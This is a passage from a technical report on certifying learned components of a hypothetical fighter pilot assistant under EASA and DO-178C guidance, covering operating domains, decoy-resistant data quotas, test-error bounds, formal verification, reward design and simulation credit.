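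*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) applied the method to a collision-avoidance system and compared the result with an earlier domain for the same task. The earlier domain had six parameters: the time until the aircraft come too close, the distance between them, their two speeds, and the other aircraft's bearing and heading. F1 needs similar parameters and several more, because it ranks many threats at once. A first version, with invented numbers, might look like this.

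| Parameter | Whole assistant (OD) | F1's network (ODD) | Requirement on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter's height | 200 to 50,000 feet | 500 to 50,000 feet | A third of engagements below 10,000 feet |
| Threats tracked at once | 1 to 16 | 1 to 8 | At least 10% of engagements with seven or eight |
| Distance to a threat | Up to 150 miles | 1 to 100 miles | At least 20% of threats within 10 miles |
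| Closing speed | Up to 4,000 knots | Up to 2,000 knots for aircraft, 4,000 for missiles | Examples across the whole range for each type |
| Age of the last measurement | Up to 5 seconds | Up to 2 seconds, or 0.5 within 10 miles | Delays copied from recorded flights |
| Type of threat | Any | 30 listed types | At least 1,000 examples of each |
| Jamming | Any | None | No jammed recordings |

The limit on closing speed depends on the type of threat, and the limit on the age of a measurement depends on distance. A missile flying at 3,000 feet per second covers about a mile in two seconds, which matters little when the missile is 80 miles away but a great deal when it is five miles away.

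The network's ranges are mostly narrower than the assistant's. EASA allows this, and in exceptional cases it also allows a wider range if training on it improves the model. Where the network's range is narrower, something other than the network has to handle the rest of the assistant's range.

The applicant then derives data requirements from the table. These include the quotas in the last column and requirements for the origin and accuracy of the data, the quality of the labels and the independence of the test set. Experts in both the aircraft system and the learned component should review the parameters, ranges and dependencies. To check that the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells and counting the examples in each. Suppose the applicant divides height, distance and closing speed into five bands each, the number of threats into four, and the age of the measurement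 into three. With 30 types of threat, that makes 45,000 cells, although the dependencies rule some of them out. Showing with 95% confidence that F1's error rate is below 1% in a single cell takes about 300 independent tests without an error, so testing all 45,000 cells would take about 13.5 million tests.

#### Monitoring the limits in flight

Under objective EXP-05, the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain, in both range and distribution. Other objectives cover monitoring the outputs and the component's confidence in them, and recording the results.

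Conventional software can easily check ranges by comparing each value with its limits many times a second. It can report, for example, that F1 has nine threats to rank when its limit is eight. Distribution is harder to monitor because it is a property of many values together. If a third of the training engagements took place below 10,000 feet, one low-level engagement would not be evidence of a change, but 50 in a row would. Analysts will therefore find most changes in distribution from recordings, after the aircraft have landed. That may be soon enough to catch a gradual change in how a squadron flies, but it is too late to help the first crew that meets a new enemy tactic.

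### An enemy who chooses the inputs

Suppose F1 ranks threats wrongly in 0.1% of ordinary engagements but in 50% of engagements where the enemy uses one unusual formation. If the formation appears in 1% of the test data, F1's average error rate is about 0.6%, which might look acceptable. An enemy who discovers the weakness can use the formation every time, raising the error rate to 50%. This can happen even though every input is still within its range and the test report was accurate when the applicant wrote it.

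New equipment causes a related problem. A missile that entered service last month is not among F1's 30 types, so it is outside the domain, but the software that identifies threats may match it to the most similar type on the list. F1 would then rank it as the older, perhaps slower missile, and a monitor checking the type would not detect the error.

#### Decoys as a share of the data

De Cacqueray and other Airbus engineers (2025) gave the most detailed published example of a design domain that allows for deception. They worked through two invented cases using a draft of ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish in June 2026. The standard's first edition focuses on supervised learning with frozen models, so it suits F1 better than F2 or F3.

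In the first case, a network finds the receiving aircraft in images from a tanker's refuelling cameras. The system must recognise F-15s and F-16s under clear and cloudy skies, over sea and desert. The engineers divide the sky conditions into four kinds of lighting (sunny and cloudy mornings, sunny and cloudy afternoons) and require a quarter of the images to show each. They also require 30% of the images to contain only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both and 10% neither. The network must still work when the boom hides part or all of the aircraft. Existing images do not cover the domain, so the engineers add synthetic ones from a simulator.

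The second case is the drone's infrared target finder, which the engineers rated DAL E. Its network has to find vehicles, infrastructure and weapons in five kinds of surroundings, by day, by night and in between, and resist decoys that imitate real targets. The engineers turn the decoy requirement into quotas, requiring decoys in 10% of the training, validation and ordinary test images and in 40% of the images in a separate robustness test. A label on each image records whether it contains a decoy.

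The quotas turn a vague requirement, robustness to decoys, into one that an auditor can check by counting. But de Cacqueray and colleagues offer the numbers as illustrations and do not derive them from any estimate of how often an enemy would use decoys. Even an accurate estimate would not stay accurate for long, since the enemy can use more or fewer decoys. The quotas also count images instead of kinds of decoy, so thousands of pictures of one inflatable tank would satisfy them.

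The quota of decoy images in a test set strongly affects the overall score. Suppose a network handles 98% of images without decoys correctly, but only half of those with decoys. It scores 93.2% on a test set with 10% decoys and 78.8% on one with 40%. An applicant should therefore report results separately for each kind of decoy, and an authority should not accept an average across the whole test set as evidence of robustness.

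A small omission in the drone case also shows why tracing matters. The system requirements include operation over desert, but the five surroundings in the refined requirements are snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and urban areas. A developer could satisfy every data quota without collecting a single desert image. In a real project, objective DA-03 requires the applicant to trace the design domain's parameters to those of the operational domain, which should reveal the omission.

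#### Conditions the customer keeps secret

De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that developers can apply the civil process to both cases, but that military secrecy weakens it at the start. A customer may not be able to tell the developer everything about how and where it will use the system. The developer then defines the domain incompletely or incorrectly, derives the wrong robustness requirements from it and collects the wrong data. The tests will not reveal the mistake, because they are based on the same definition. Secrecy can also leave the developer with too few real recordings to judge whether the data are representative.

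They recommend involving the customer in training the model and using synthetic data. Synthetic data can fill gaps that the developer knows about, but someone who knows the secret conditions still has to specify what to simulate. For F1, the air force might have recordings of five enemy missiles whose characteristics it will not release to the manufacturer. It could run F1 against them in its own laboratory and return only the scores. This would show whether F1 fails, but the manufacturer would struggle to correct a failure it could not examine. Cleared engineers working at the air force's site could do more to correct it. In either case, the certifying authority needs access to the complete domain, or it will approve F1 for conditions it hasn't seen.

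### Deception inside the limits

A decoy 30 miles away, closing at 600 knots and imitating a listed type of fighter, is inside every range in F1's table. A range monitor therefore detects no problem, even if F1 puts the decoy at the top of the list and a real fighter below it.

EASA calls data of this kind "novelties". They lie inside all the existing parameter ranges but would fall outside the domain if the applicant had described it properly, with at least one more parameter. An outlier, by contrast, lies outside the range of at least one existing parameter. The usual remedy for a novelty is to analyse it and extend the description. This works for a forgotten physical condition, such as ice on a sensor, because engineers can learn to measure it. It works much less well for decoys. The applicant could add a row reading "decoys: none", but to enforce that limit the monitor would have to distinguish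 decoys from aircraft, which the enemy has made difficult.

EASA also describes evasion attacks, in which small changes to a model's inputs cause large changes in its outputs. In its example, someone projects images onto a runway so that a landing aid warns of an object that isn't there. Such an input may be even harder to notice than a decoy because it can differ very little from an ordinary input.

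#### Out-of-distribution detection

A range monitor checks each value separately. An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether a whole set of inputs resembles the training data, so it can detect combinations that F1 was not trained on. An altitude of 45,000 feet and a speed of 120 knots may each be ordinary, but a fighter flying that high and that slowly would be very unusual. The detector could also flag a new missile whose flight differs from that of every listed type.

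A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs is weakest against decoys that closely copy familiar aircraft. It also raises false alarms. If F1 updates its ranking ten times a second and the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs, it will flag an average of six updates a minute, and pilots will soon learn to ignore it. The developers can raise the threshold, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar inputs. Measuring that trade-off requires examples from outside the operating domain, so the developers have to guess what those inputs will look like.

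F1 may assign high confidence to a decoy because the decoy looks like a typical fighter, so the network's own confidence cannot replace a detector.

#### Comparing independent sensors

A decoy that resembles an aircraft on radar may not resemble one in infrared. If the fighter carries both sensors, conventional software can compare them and mark a contact when they disagree. The great advantage of this check is that it does not depend on what F1 learned.

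Sensors can also give different results when there is no deception. Cloud can hide a real aircraft from the infrared sensor, and the radar may have a longer range. A rule that deleted every contact detected by only one sensor would therefore remove real threats, and an enemy could exploit it by blinding the other sensor. It is safer to let the comparison add a warning to a contact but never remove the contact. The comparison also fails if the enemy deceives both sensors, or if the sensors share a component, such as the computer that combines their tracks.

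F1's hazardous rating depends on the warning receiver being independent. If the makers add the receiver to the comparison, its alarm must still reach the pilot by a separate path. Otherwise, an error in the comparison could block the alarm that is supposed to protect the pilot from errors in F1.

#### Adversarial testing

For objective LM-13, EASA expects tests with out-of-distribution inputs and with adversarial inputs, which testers design to disrupt the component rather than derive from its requirements. Testers can use optimisation software to search for small input changes that reverse F1's ranking, then add the altered inputs to the training data. Unlike the in-flight checks, this work can remove a weakness before the enemy finds it. De Cacqueray and colleagues also recommend adversarial training and testing.

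A search covers only the changes that the testers allow. If they let the software alter distance and speed but not the number of contacts, they will not find an attack that uses many contacts. They should also concentrate on changes an enemy could cause, since a weakness that requires an aircraft to jump five miles in a second matters little. Formal methods can prove properties of a network mathematically. EASA considers them promising for this work but notes that they are so far limited to local evaluations. For F1, that might mean proving that the ranking stays the same when the values in one engagement change slightly, but the proof would not extend to other engagements.

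Once the makers have trained F1 on the attacks they found, those attacks are no longer independent evidence. The makers need a new set of attacks, preferably from a team that did not see the first set. Even then, a failed search shows only that this team found no weakness with its methods in the time it had.

### A narrow domain or a broad one

F1's design domain excludes jamming, unlisted types and more than eight threats. This makes the evidence manageable, but an enemy is likely to jam the radar, and a large battle may involve more than eight threats. Even if F1 is well tested, it could spend much of a war outside its domain.

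A broader domain needs far more evidence. Adding jamming to the table at just three levels (none, light and heavy) would triple the number of cells to 135,000 and the number of tests to 40.5 million. Real examples of the new conditions would be the hardest to obtain, because air forces rarely record an enemy's wartime jamming. An applicant who wrote "any jamming" in the table would have no data to support most of what that entry covers.

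The better compromise is probably a broad domain for the whole assistant and a narrower one for F1, with conventional software handling the conditions that fall only in the broader one. The applicant can widen F1's domain later, one condition at a time, as data become available. The customer should state the minimum share of combat time that F1 must be within its domain. If F1 is within its domain for 40% of combat time in simulated missions, the authority may still find it safe, but the air force may decide that it is not worth buying.

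#### What happens when F1 leaves its domain

When the monitor finds F1 outside the domain, F1 should still show the pilot every contact. A written rule could replace the network's ranking, listing missiles by estimated time of arrival, followed by aircraft by distance, with "basic ranking" on the display. The assistant should return to the learned ranking only after the inputs have stayed within the domain for several seconds, or the list could keep changing order while the pilot is reading it.

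F2 has no equally simple substitute. If its inputs leave its own design domain, it should withdraw its recommendation and tell the pilot to choose a turn. If F3 is already flying a turn, it should probably finish it within the limits of its monitor, as it does when fuel runs low during a turn. F4 should keep control of the radar until the pilot asks for it, since handing over several tasks at once could overload the pilot.

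An enemy who cannot deceive F1 may be able to create enough contacts or interference to push it out of its domain, and could do this to every fighter in a formation at once. The hazard assessment rated the loss of F1 as minor because the pilot could turn to the warning receiver. That rating needs review if the same interference can disable the receiver. The applicant should test simultaneous exits in a simulator by switching several aircraft to the basic ranking during an attack, when the pilots have the least time to adjust.

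## Assuring a neural network, and what "non-deterministic" means

Once the applicant has defined F1's domain, the developers have to show that F1 works in it. Engineers sometimes object that this is impossible because neural networks are non-deterministic. The UK's Military Aviation Authority called AI inherently non-deterministic in 2024 but dropped the description a year later. De Cacqueray and colleagues call machine-learning models probabilistic. Both words can refer to several properties, most of which the example assistant either lacks or could lose through ordinary engineering.

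### What the word can mean

Mathematically, a frozen network is as deterministic as an autopilot's rule. F1's parameters do not change in flight, so the same measurements give the same ranking every time. A network may output a probability, such as a 93% chance that a contact is a missile, but the same measurements will always give 93%. De Cacqueray and colleagues use "probabilistic" in a similar sense, to mean that the model infers the most likely answer from its examples. Variation or unpredictability can still arise in five ways.

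| Source | Example assistant | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding and processor timing | Possible in all four networks | Engineers can remove or limit it |
| Random choice of output | Possible in F2 and F3 | Engineers can switch it off |
| Random steps in training | All four networks | The authority approves one finished network |
| Learning in service | None | Conflicts with existing standards |
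| Repeatable behaviour that is hard to predict | All four networks | No complete remedy |

Rounding makes a total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and may combine their results in whatever order they finish, so a network can give slightly different outputs for identical inputs. In F1, this would matter only when two threats have almost equal scores and swap places between updates. Engineers can prevent the variation by fixing the order of the additions or by using whole numbers, for which the order makes no difference.

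The time a calculation takes can also vary, because programs on the same chip compete for memory. The software standard DO-178C already requires developers to analyse the worst-case time. This is easier for a simple network than for much conventional software, because the network performs the same number of multiplications whatever its inputs.

Language models deliberately add randomness by calculating a probability for each possible next word and drawing one at random. The same question can therefore get two different answers. Many reinforcement-learning agents also draw their actions at random during training, so that they try moves they would otherwise miss. F3's makers can turn this off by having the agent always take the most probable action, but they have to test that version because it flies differently from the one they trained. An enemy may also learn to anticipate a fighter that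 always turns the same way when attacked. If the air force wanted to keep the random choice, the aircraft could record the starting number of its random-number generator, which would let engineers replay the flight exactly.

Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. EASA lists this "stochastic origin" among the reasons people have trouble understanding a model's behaviour. Two runs on the same data can produce networks with equal scores that make different mistakes, so evidence about one network does not apply to the other. Developers should still repeat the training several times to see how much the scores vary. If they stay between 97.9% and 98.1%, the method is stable. If they range from 91% to 98%, the best network may have done well on that particular test by chance.

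DO-178C does not ban non-deterministic software by name. Learning in service conflicts most directly with the standard, because the software in the aircraft has to be the version the authority approved.

The serious obstacle is behaviour that is repeatable but hard to predict. With the autopilot rule, an engineer who knows the command for a height error of 100 feet can work out the command for 200 feet. F1 could rank a missile correctly at 8.0 and 8.2 miles but wrongly at 8.1, and nobody would know without running it at 8.1. Engineers cannot run every case. If each of 20 measurements could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer testing a million per second would need about three million years. According to mefby, EASA accepts in the draft of Issue 3 that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and aims to limit and manage the uncertainty.

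### What DO-178C requires

The American standards body RTCA published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the same text as ED-12C. The standard sets 71 objectives for software at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. Most of them concern a chain of increasingly detailed documents. High-level requirements state what the software has to do. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. Developers trace requirements down to the code and every piece of code back up to a requirement.

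They derive the tests from the requirements as well, including tests with abnormal inputs. They then measure how much of the code those tests have exercised, which is called structural coverage. If some code has never run, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something that nobody asked for. The measure gets stricter with the assurance level. Consider a hand-written rule for ranking threats:

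if (missile in flight AND arrival within 15 seconds) OR pilot has marked the threat, put it first

At level C, the tests must execute every statement, so one test where the rule applies is enough. At level B, they must also include a case where the rule does not apply. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests.

#### Why full coverage of a network proves little

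The code that runs a network is very short. It repeats the same weighted sum for each unit and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. A single engagement executes every line, and because some totals will be positive and others negative, it also covers both outcomes of the only decision in the code. The coverage report would then show 100%, even for a network with random parameters.

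A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are data. DO-178C classes files of this kind as "parameter data items" and requires developers to check that each value is correct. They can do this for a table of runway lengths, but not for the 5,829 parameters of the small network described at the start, because no requirement gives the correct value of any of them.

Researchers have suggested measuring test coverage by the network's units instead of lines of code, for instance by requiring tests that switch each unit on and off at least once. This requirement is easy to meet, but it doesn't cover combinations of units. The small network has 128 units in its two inner layers, which could form up to 2¹²⁸ on-off patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸. DO-178C is still useful for showing that the code performs the network's arithmetic correctly, but the applicant needs other evidence that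 the arithmetic gives good answers.

### The W-shaped process

Learning assurance is EASA's attempt to supply that evidence. EASA and Daedalean set out the steps in a 2020 report and discussed them further in *CoDANN II* (2021). Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. Learning assurance joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, developers train a model and check it. In the second, they turn the model into flight software and check it again. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, places the W beneath the ordinary V for the whole system, so requirements come down from the system and test results go back up to it.

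| Step | Work | Evidence due for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Pass system requirements down to the learned component and define its domain | Traceable requirements, with accuracy targets for each kind of threat |
| Data management | Collect, label and divide the data | Counts against the quotas, checks on the labels, separation of the datasets |
| Learning management | Choose the type of network, the cost function and the settings | Reasons for each choice and a record of the training software |
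| Training | Set the parameters | Results on training and validation data, and from repeated runs |
| Model verification | Test the trained model on unseen data | Error rates with margins, and results for stability and robustness |
| Implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer | A list of differences from the trained model, and DO-178C evidence for the code |
| Integration | Test the converted model on that computer and within the system | Repeated accuracy tests, timing, and results against the original requirements |

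A separate check of the data and the learning process runs alongside these steps. People who did not train the network should do this check, because a team that misunderstood the domain may repeat the mistake in its own tests.

#### Requirements and data

De Cacqueray and colleagues worked through the first steps for their tanker camera, which they rated DAL D. They divided the learned component into three parts. Conventional software shrinks the image, the network draws a box around each aircraft it finds, and a second piece of conventional software converts each box to coordinates in the original image. They score each box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. They average the network's precision over ten thresholds for this score, from 0.5 to 0.95, and require a minimum average.

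An auditor can check such a requirement, but the average could hide poor performance on one type of aircraft. The requirement would need a separate F1 target for each kind of threat, because a high score on distant fighters does not make up for missed missiles.

They also require every image to belong to only one dataset. That rule is too weak for video, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network is tested on an image almost the same as one it was trained on. F1's developers should therefore place each whole engagement in a single dataset.

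Labels can be wrong even when a rule defines them exactly. The developers are to sort the tanker camera's images into sunny and cloudy mornings and afternoons by average brightness. Brightness might separate sun from cloud, but it can hardly separate a sunny morning from a sunny afternoon. The images would appear to meet the quotas even though some labels were wrong. Comparing a sample of the labels with the recorded time of each flight would expose the problem.

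#### Training and model verification

During training, developers watch for two opposite faults. If F1 misranks 6% of the training examples and 6.2% of the validation examples, the network may be too simple, or the pilots may have labelled similar situations differently. If it misranks 1% and 6% respectively, it has largely memorised the training data. EASA expects applicants to address this trade-off between bias and variance.

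The tanker project keeps three test sets for the finished model. One measures performance on ordinary new images, another measures robustness in difficult conditions, and the third tests whether the network's confidence scores are realistic. If F1 gives 1,000 rankings with 90% confidence, about 900 should be right. If only 600 are, the scores could mislead the pilot and any monitor that relies on them.

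#### Implementation and integration

To fit F1 on the aircraft's computer, its developers might store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, which allows only 256 values, about 0.008 apart if the parameters lie between −1 and 1. The converted network could score 98.0% on 10,000 test cases, the same as the original, and still answer 300 of them differently, if it corrected 150 errors and made 150 new ones. The developers should compare the two versions case by case and examine the new errors. If several involve missiles at short range, the conversion has damaged F1 even though its score has not changed.

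### How much 10,000 test cases show

A test score is only an estimate, so the applicant has to state how far it could be from the true error rate. EASA expects a quantified bound. A simple one comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages. Suppose the n test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases F1 will meet in service. The chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than ε is then at most

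2 × e^(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to δ, the chance of being wrong that the applicant will accept, and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, and the square root is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If F1 misranks 2% of the test cases, its true error rate is between about 0.6% and 3.4%, with 95% confidence. Because of the square root, a margin ten times smaller requires 100 times as many cases. A margin of 0.01 percentage points requires about 184 million cases.

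This bound is too pessimistic for rare errors, because it also has to hold for a network that is wrong half the time. The earlier estimates for F2 used the binomial distribution, which gives a much lower limit when there are few or no errors. If F1 made no errors in 10,000 cases, its true error rate would be below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, and about 30,000 error-free cases would lower the limit to 0.01%. A single error in 10,000 cases would raise the limit to about 0.05%. The applicant should choose the method before the tests begin, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever gives the better figure.

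Neither calculation is valid if the test cases depend on each other. Suppose the 10,000 cases are 50 moments from each of 200 engagements. If the moments within an engagement are nearly identical, the effective number of cases is closer to 200, and Hoeffding's margin grows from 1.4 to 9.6 percentage points.

Choosing among many networks also widens the margin. If the developers train 100 networks, test them all on the same 10,000 cases and keep the best, part of its score may be due to luck. To cover all 100 networks at once, the formula uses ln(200/δ) instead of ln(2/δ), which gives a margin of 2.0 points. If the developers keep adjusting the network in response to the test results, this correction is too small, and they need a new test set.

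Some bounds on a network's error rate use only the training data and a measure of how flexible the network is, so they don't require a test set. For large networks, however, these bounds are often above 100%, which makes them useless.

The bound no longer holds once an enemy makes rare situations common, so the applicant should calculate a separate bound for the conditions an enemy could create.

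### Proofs about a network

Formal verification uses mathematics to check a system's behavior for every input in a stated range, not just the inputs that somebody tested. The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for many aircraft computers. In 2016, Julian and colleagues showed that neural networks could imitate the table in a small fraction of the space. The version that researchers later verified had 45 networks, which together took up less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 units and scored five pieces of advice: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

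In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One was that the advice is a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Each unit in the networks is either on, and passes on a positive total, or off, and outputs zero. Once the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, and a solver can work out whether any input in the range leads to the wrong advice. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ patterns, so Reluplex leaves each unit undecided for as long as possible and rules out large groups of patterns together. It proved many of the properties, found counterexamples to others and ran out of time on some checks.

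Later research showed that such proofs do not guarantee safe flight. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that a network can violate a proven property when it runs on a real computer, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters by working backwards from collisions. They found situations in which an early network version of ACAS Xu would give a series of instructions that ended in a collision. The published standard for ACAS Xu uses tables, and the networks have remained a research example.

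#### What developers can prove now

Another method, abstract interpretation, calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If an input lies between 0 and 1, a unit that doubles it and adds 1 must give a result between 1 and 3. Carrying such ranges through every layer gives limits on the output. The method is fast, but the limits can be too wide. If two units copy the same input and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other, the answer is always 0. Simple range arithmetic gives −1 to 1, because it does not track that the copies are equal. A failed proof may therefore mean that the network is wrong or only that the limits are too wide.

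*(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* applies this approach to networks that estimate the distance an aircraft needs to stop. It also covers "hypersafety" properties, which compare two or more runs of a network. One such property might be that a wetter runway never shortens the estimate when everything else is equal. F1 needs properties like this, such as that a nearer missile never ranks below an otherwise identical one farther away. If its network scores each threat separately, checking that property means comparing two runs.

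Newer tools can verify image networks with millions of parameters, but usually only for small changes around one image. The small network described at the start has fewer units than an ACAS Xu network but takes 20 measurements instead of five, which makes wide input ranges much harder to cover. F1's makers could probably prove that such a network follows a few simple rules, and they should do so for the converted version with its actual rounding. For F2, a useful proof would also need a model of how the aircraft moves after the pilot accepts the advice. Proving that F2 recommends good tactics would first require an exact definition of a good tactic.

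### ED-324/ARP6983 and reinforcement learning

ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to turn the W-shaped process into an industry standard. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on AI since 2019. By August 2025 it had published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The draft has separate parts on the system and its safety, designing the model, and implementing it. Developers would still use DO-178C for the software and DO-254 for complex hardware.

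The standard missed its original target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September 2025. In June 2026, slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-related systems, gave the end of 2026 as the planned date. No announcement of the standard's publication appears to have followed. An applicant who wants to use it now should give the draft's date in the MCRI.

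The first edition covers only supervised learning with frozen models, which excludes F2 and F3. EUROCAE plans a separate report on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027. Filling those gaps will take longer.

#### What changes when there is no fixed dataset

In supervised learning, the developers can finish the dataset before training starts, and an auditor can inspect it. A reinforcement-learning agent such as F3 produces its own data during training by acting in the simulator and observing the results, so the situations it meets change as its behaviour changes. If it learns early to turn left, it may get little practice at turning right.

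EASA's Proposed Issue 3 extends learning assurance to cover this. In mefby's account, the first V of the W now manages training scenarios as well as data, and the applicant needs evidence that the agent can handle situations it did not encounter in training. For F3, the scenarios would specify where each missile starts, how fast it flies, the fighter's height and fuel, and how often each combination occurs. Developers would hold back some scenarios for testing, as they do with labelled examples for F1.

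The reward also needs review, because it takes the place of the correct answers. Suppose F3 earns 1 point for surviving and loses 1 point if the aircraft is destroyed, whatever the cause. With a level turn, the missile destroys the aircraft 10% of the time. With a steep dive, the missile destroys it 2% of the time, and hitting the ground destroys it another 5% of the time. The average reward is 0.80 for the turn and 0.86 for the dive, so F3 learns to dive. If F3 loses 3 points for hitting the ground instead, the average for the dive falls to 0.76 and F3 learns to turn. Choosing between these rewards means deciding which kinds of accident are acceptable, so engineers should trace the reward to the safety requirements and not leave it to whoever sets up the training.

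*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, the safety-case method that the MAA suggests to applicants, for reinforcement learning. Its example is a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without running out of energy, hitting obstacles or spending too long in unsafe zones. The method gives F3's makers a structure for their safety argument, but a simulated vehicle is a much easier case than a fighter evading a missile. According to AVweb, the programme for EASA's AI conference in September 2026 still included reinforcement learning as a research subject.

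### Explanations for developers and investigators

EASA separates the explanations that pilots need in flight from those that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need. Investigators have more time than a pilot and can use far more detail. Suppose a fighter is lost after F1 puts a missile fourth on its list. If the aircraft recorded the inputs, the outputs and the version of the network, investigators can rerun the same network on the ground. Recording 20 measurements for each of eight threats ten times a second takes only about 23 megabytes an hour. The replay is exact only if the engineers have fixed the order of the arithmetic, which is a good reason to fix it even when the variations look harmless.

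Investigators can then change one input at a time. If the missile moves to the top when they reduce the age of its last measurement from 1.8 seconds to 0.2, the measurement's age affected the ranking. They would next check whether F1 makes the same mistake with other old measurements and whether the training data contained enough of them. Developers can use the same method before certification to find out whether F1 ranks threats for sensible reasons. A network might score well by relying on an accidental feature of the recordings, such as the exercise range where the pilots flew, and then fail elsewhere.

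Automatic explanation tools need testing too. Many highlight the inputs that supposedly influenced an answer most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of image networks with random ones and found that some tools produced nearly the same highlights as before. Those highlights could not have explained what the network had learned. An investigator should therefore treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the network with changed inputs.

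### The first civil approvals

No civil authority appears to have announced the approval of a safety-critical learned system for an aircraft. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) reported in October 2025 that there had been none. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first applications within 12 months, starting with warnings that an aircraft may run off the end of the runway. EASA approved a runway-overrun warning system for Embraer's E2 jets in July 2026. However, Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) describes algorithms that use speed, weight, flap setting, braking and runway condition, and does not mention machine learning, so the system should not count as the first AI approval.

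Daedalean's traffic detector, which uses cameras to find other aircraft and show them to the pilot, has probably been the most advanced trial of EASA's objectives on a real product. The company applied to EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) together, with one version for aeroplanes and one for helicopters, both at DAL C. Its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that nobody had begun a practical test of the new concepts before this project. AIN (2025) reported that staff from both regulators had spent several weeks at Daedalean's offices and completed two of four audits. It expected certification by the end of that year.

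In the usual sequence, the first two audits cover the plans and the development work, and the last two cover verification and the final results. If Daedalean's audits followed that order, the regulators had yet to judge most of the test evidence about what the network had learned. Aerospace Testing International reported that Destinus, a European maker of military drones, completed its $225 million purchase of Daedalean in January 2026.

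American work on assurance methods is also unfinished. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, says it is still unclear how to certify learned flight control and collision avoidance with confidence.

Approval of Daedalean's detector would help F1, because F1 and the detector both give the pilot information without recommending an action. F1 would also have to be at DAL C under EASA's present limits, and the approval would show which margins, datasets and audits regulators accept at that level. F2 and F3 would gain less, because the detector neither recommends manoeuvres nor flies them.

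## How far simulation can count as evidence

F2 and F3 learned their manoeuvres in a simulator, and most of the evidence about them will also come from simulators, because real missile engagements are rare and dangerous and air forces keep the recordings secret. An applicant can simulate hundreds of thousands of attacks in a day, but the authority has to decide how much the results prove about a real attack.

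### What certification credit means

An applicant earns certification credit for a simulation when the authority accepts its results in place of a test it would otherwise require. EASA's helicopter rules allow calculations that are as accurate as flight tests to replace them. *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (Padfield, van't Hoff and colleagues, 2023) builds on those rules and distinguishes four levels of influence a simulation can have on the certification decision.

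| Level | What the simulation does | Example for F2 |
|---|---|---|
| De-risking | Prepares the flight tests and reveals hazards | Test pilots rehearse F2's turns before flying them |
| Critical-point analysis | Finds the conditions most worth flying | Engineers simulate 10,000 turns, and pilots fly the 20 that come closest to the ground |
| Partial credit | Replaces some of the flight tests | Pilots fly with light and heavy loads, and the simulator covers the loads in between |
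| Full credit | Replaces all the certification flights for one requirement | Nobody flies F2's turns for certification |

Padfield and colleagues accept that simulation alone cannot yet earn full credit across all the helicopter flight requirements. They published a book edition of the guidance in April 2026. In September, EUROCAE's *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* (2026) extended this use of simulation to vertical take-off aircraft, including tests of failures and turbulence that would be dangerous to carry out in flight. Both texts deal with how an aircraft handles, whereas F2's advice also depends on what a missile does.

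For a British fighter, the relevant rule is the Military Aviation Authority's *Digital Models and Simulations Supporting Airworthiness-Related Decision-Making*. It calls for an MCRI for each simulation, or group of similar ones, that an applicant wants to use as certification evidence. The work required depends on how much the simulation influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. An example matrix in the rule's second issue combines these two factors into levels A to D, which are separate from DALs. A third issue replaced the second in May 2025, and the only change the Authority listed was a new footnote.

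In that matrix, a decision that could kill one or two people taking part in the flight is "critical", one class below "catastrophic". F2 is in this class because it could kill its pilot. If simulation is the controlling evidence for F2, the simulator is at level A, and the applicant has to meet every requirement of the chosen simulation standard and add safety arguments. If flight tests reduce the simulation's influence to moderate, the simulator falls to level B, and the applicant no longer has to add those arguments. Level C, where the applicant can negotiate which requirements apply, applies only if the simulation has minor or negligible influence.

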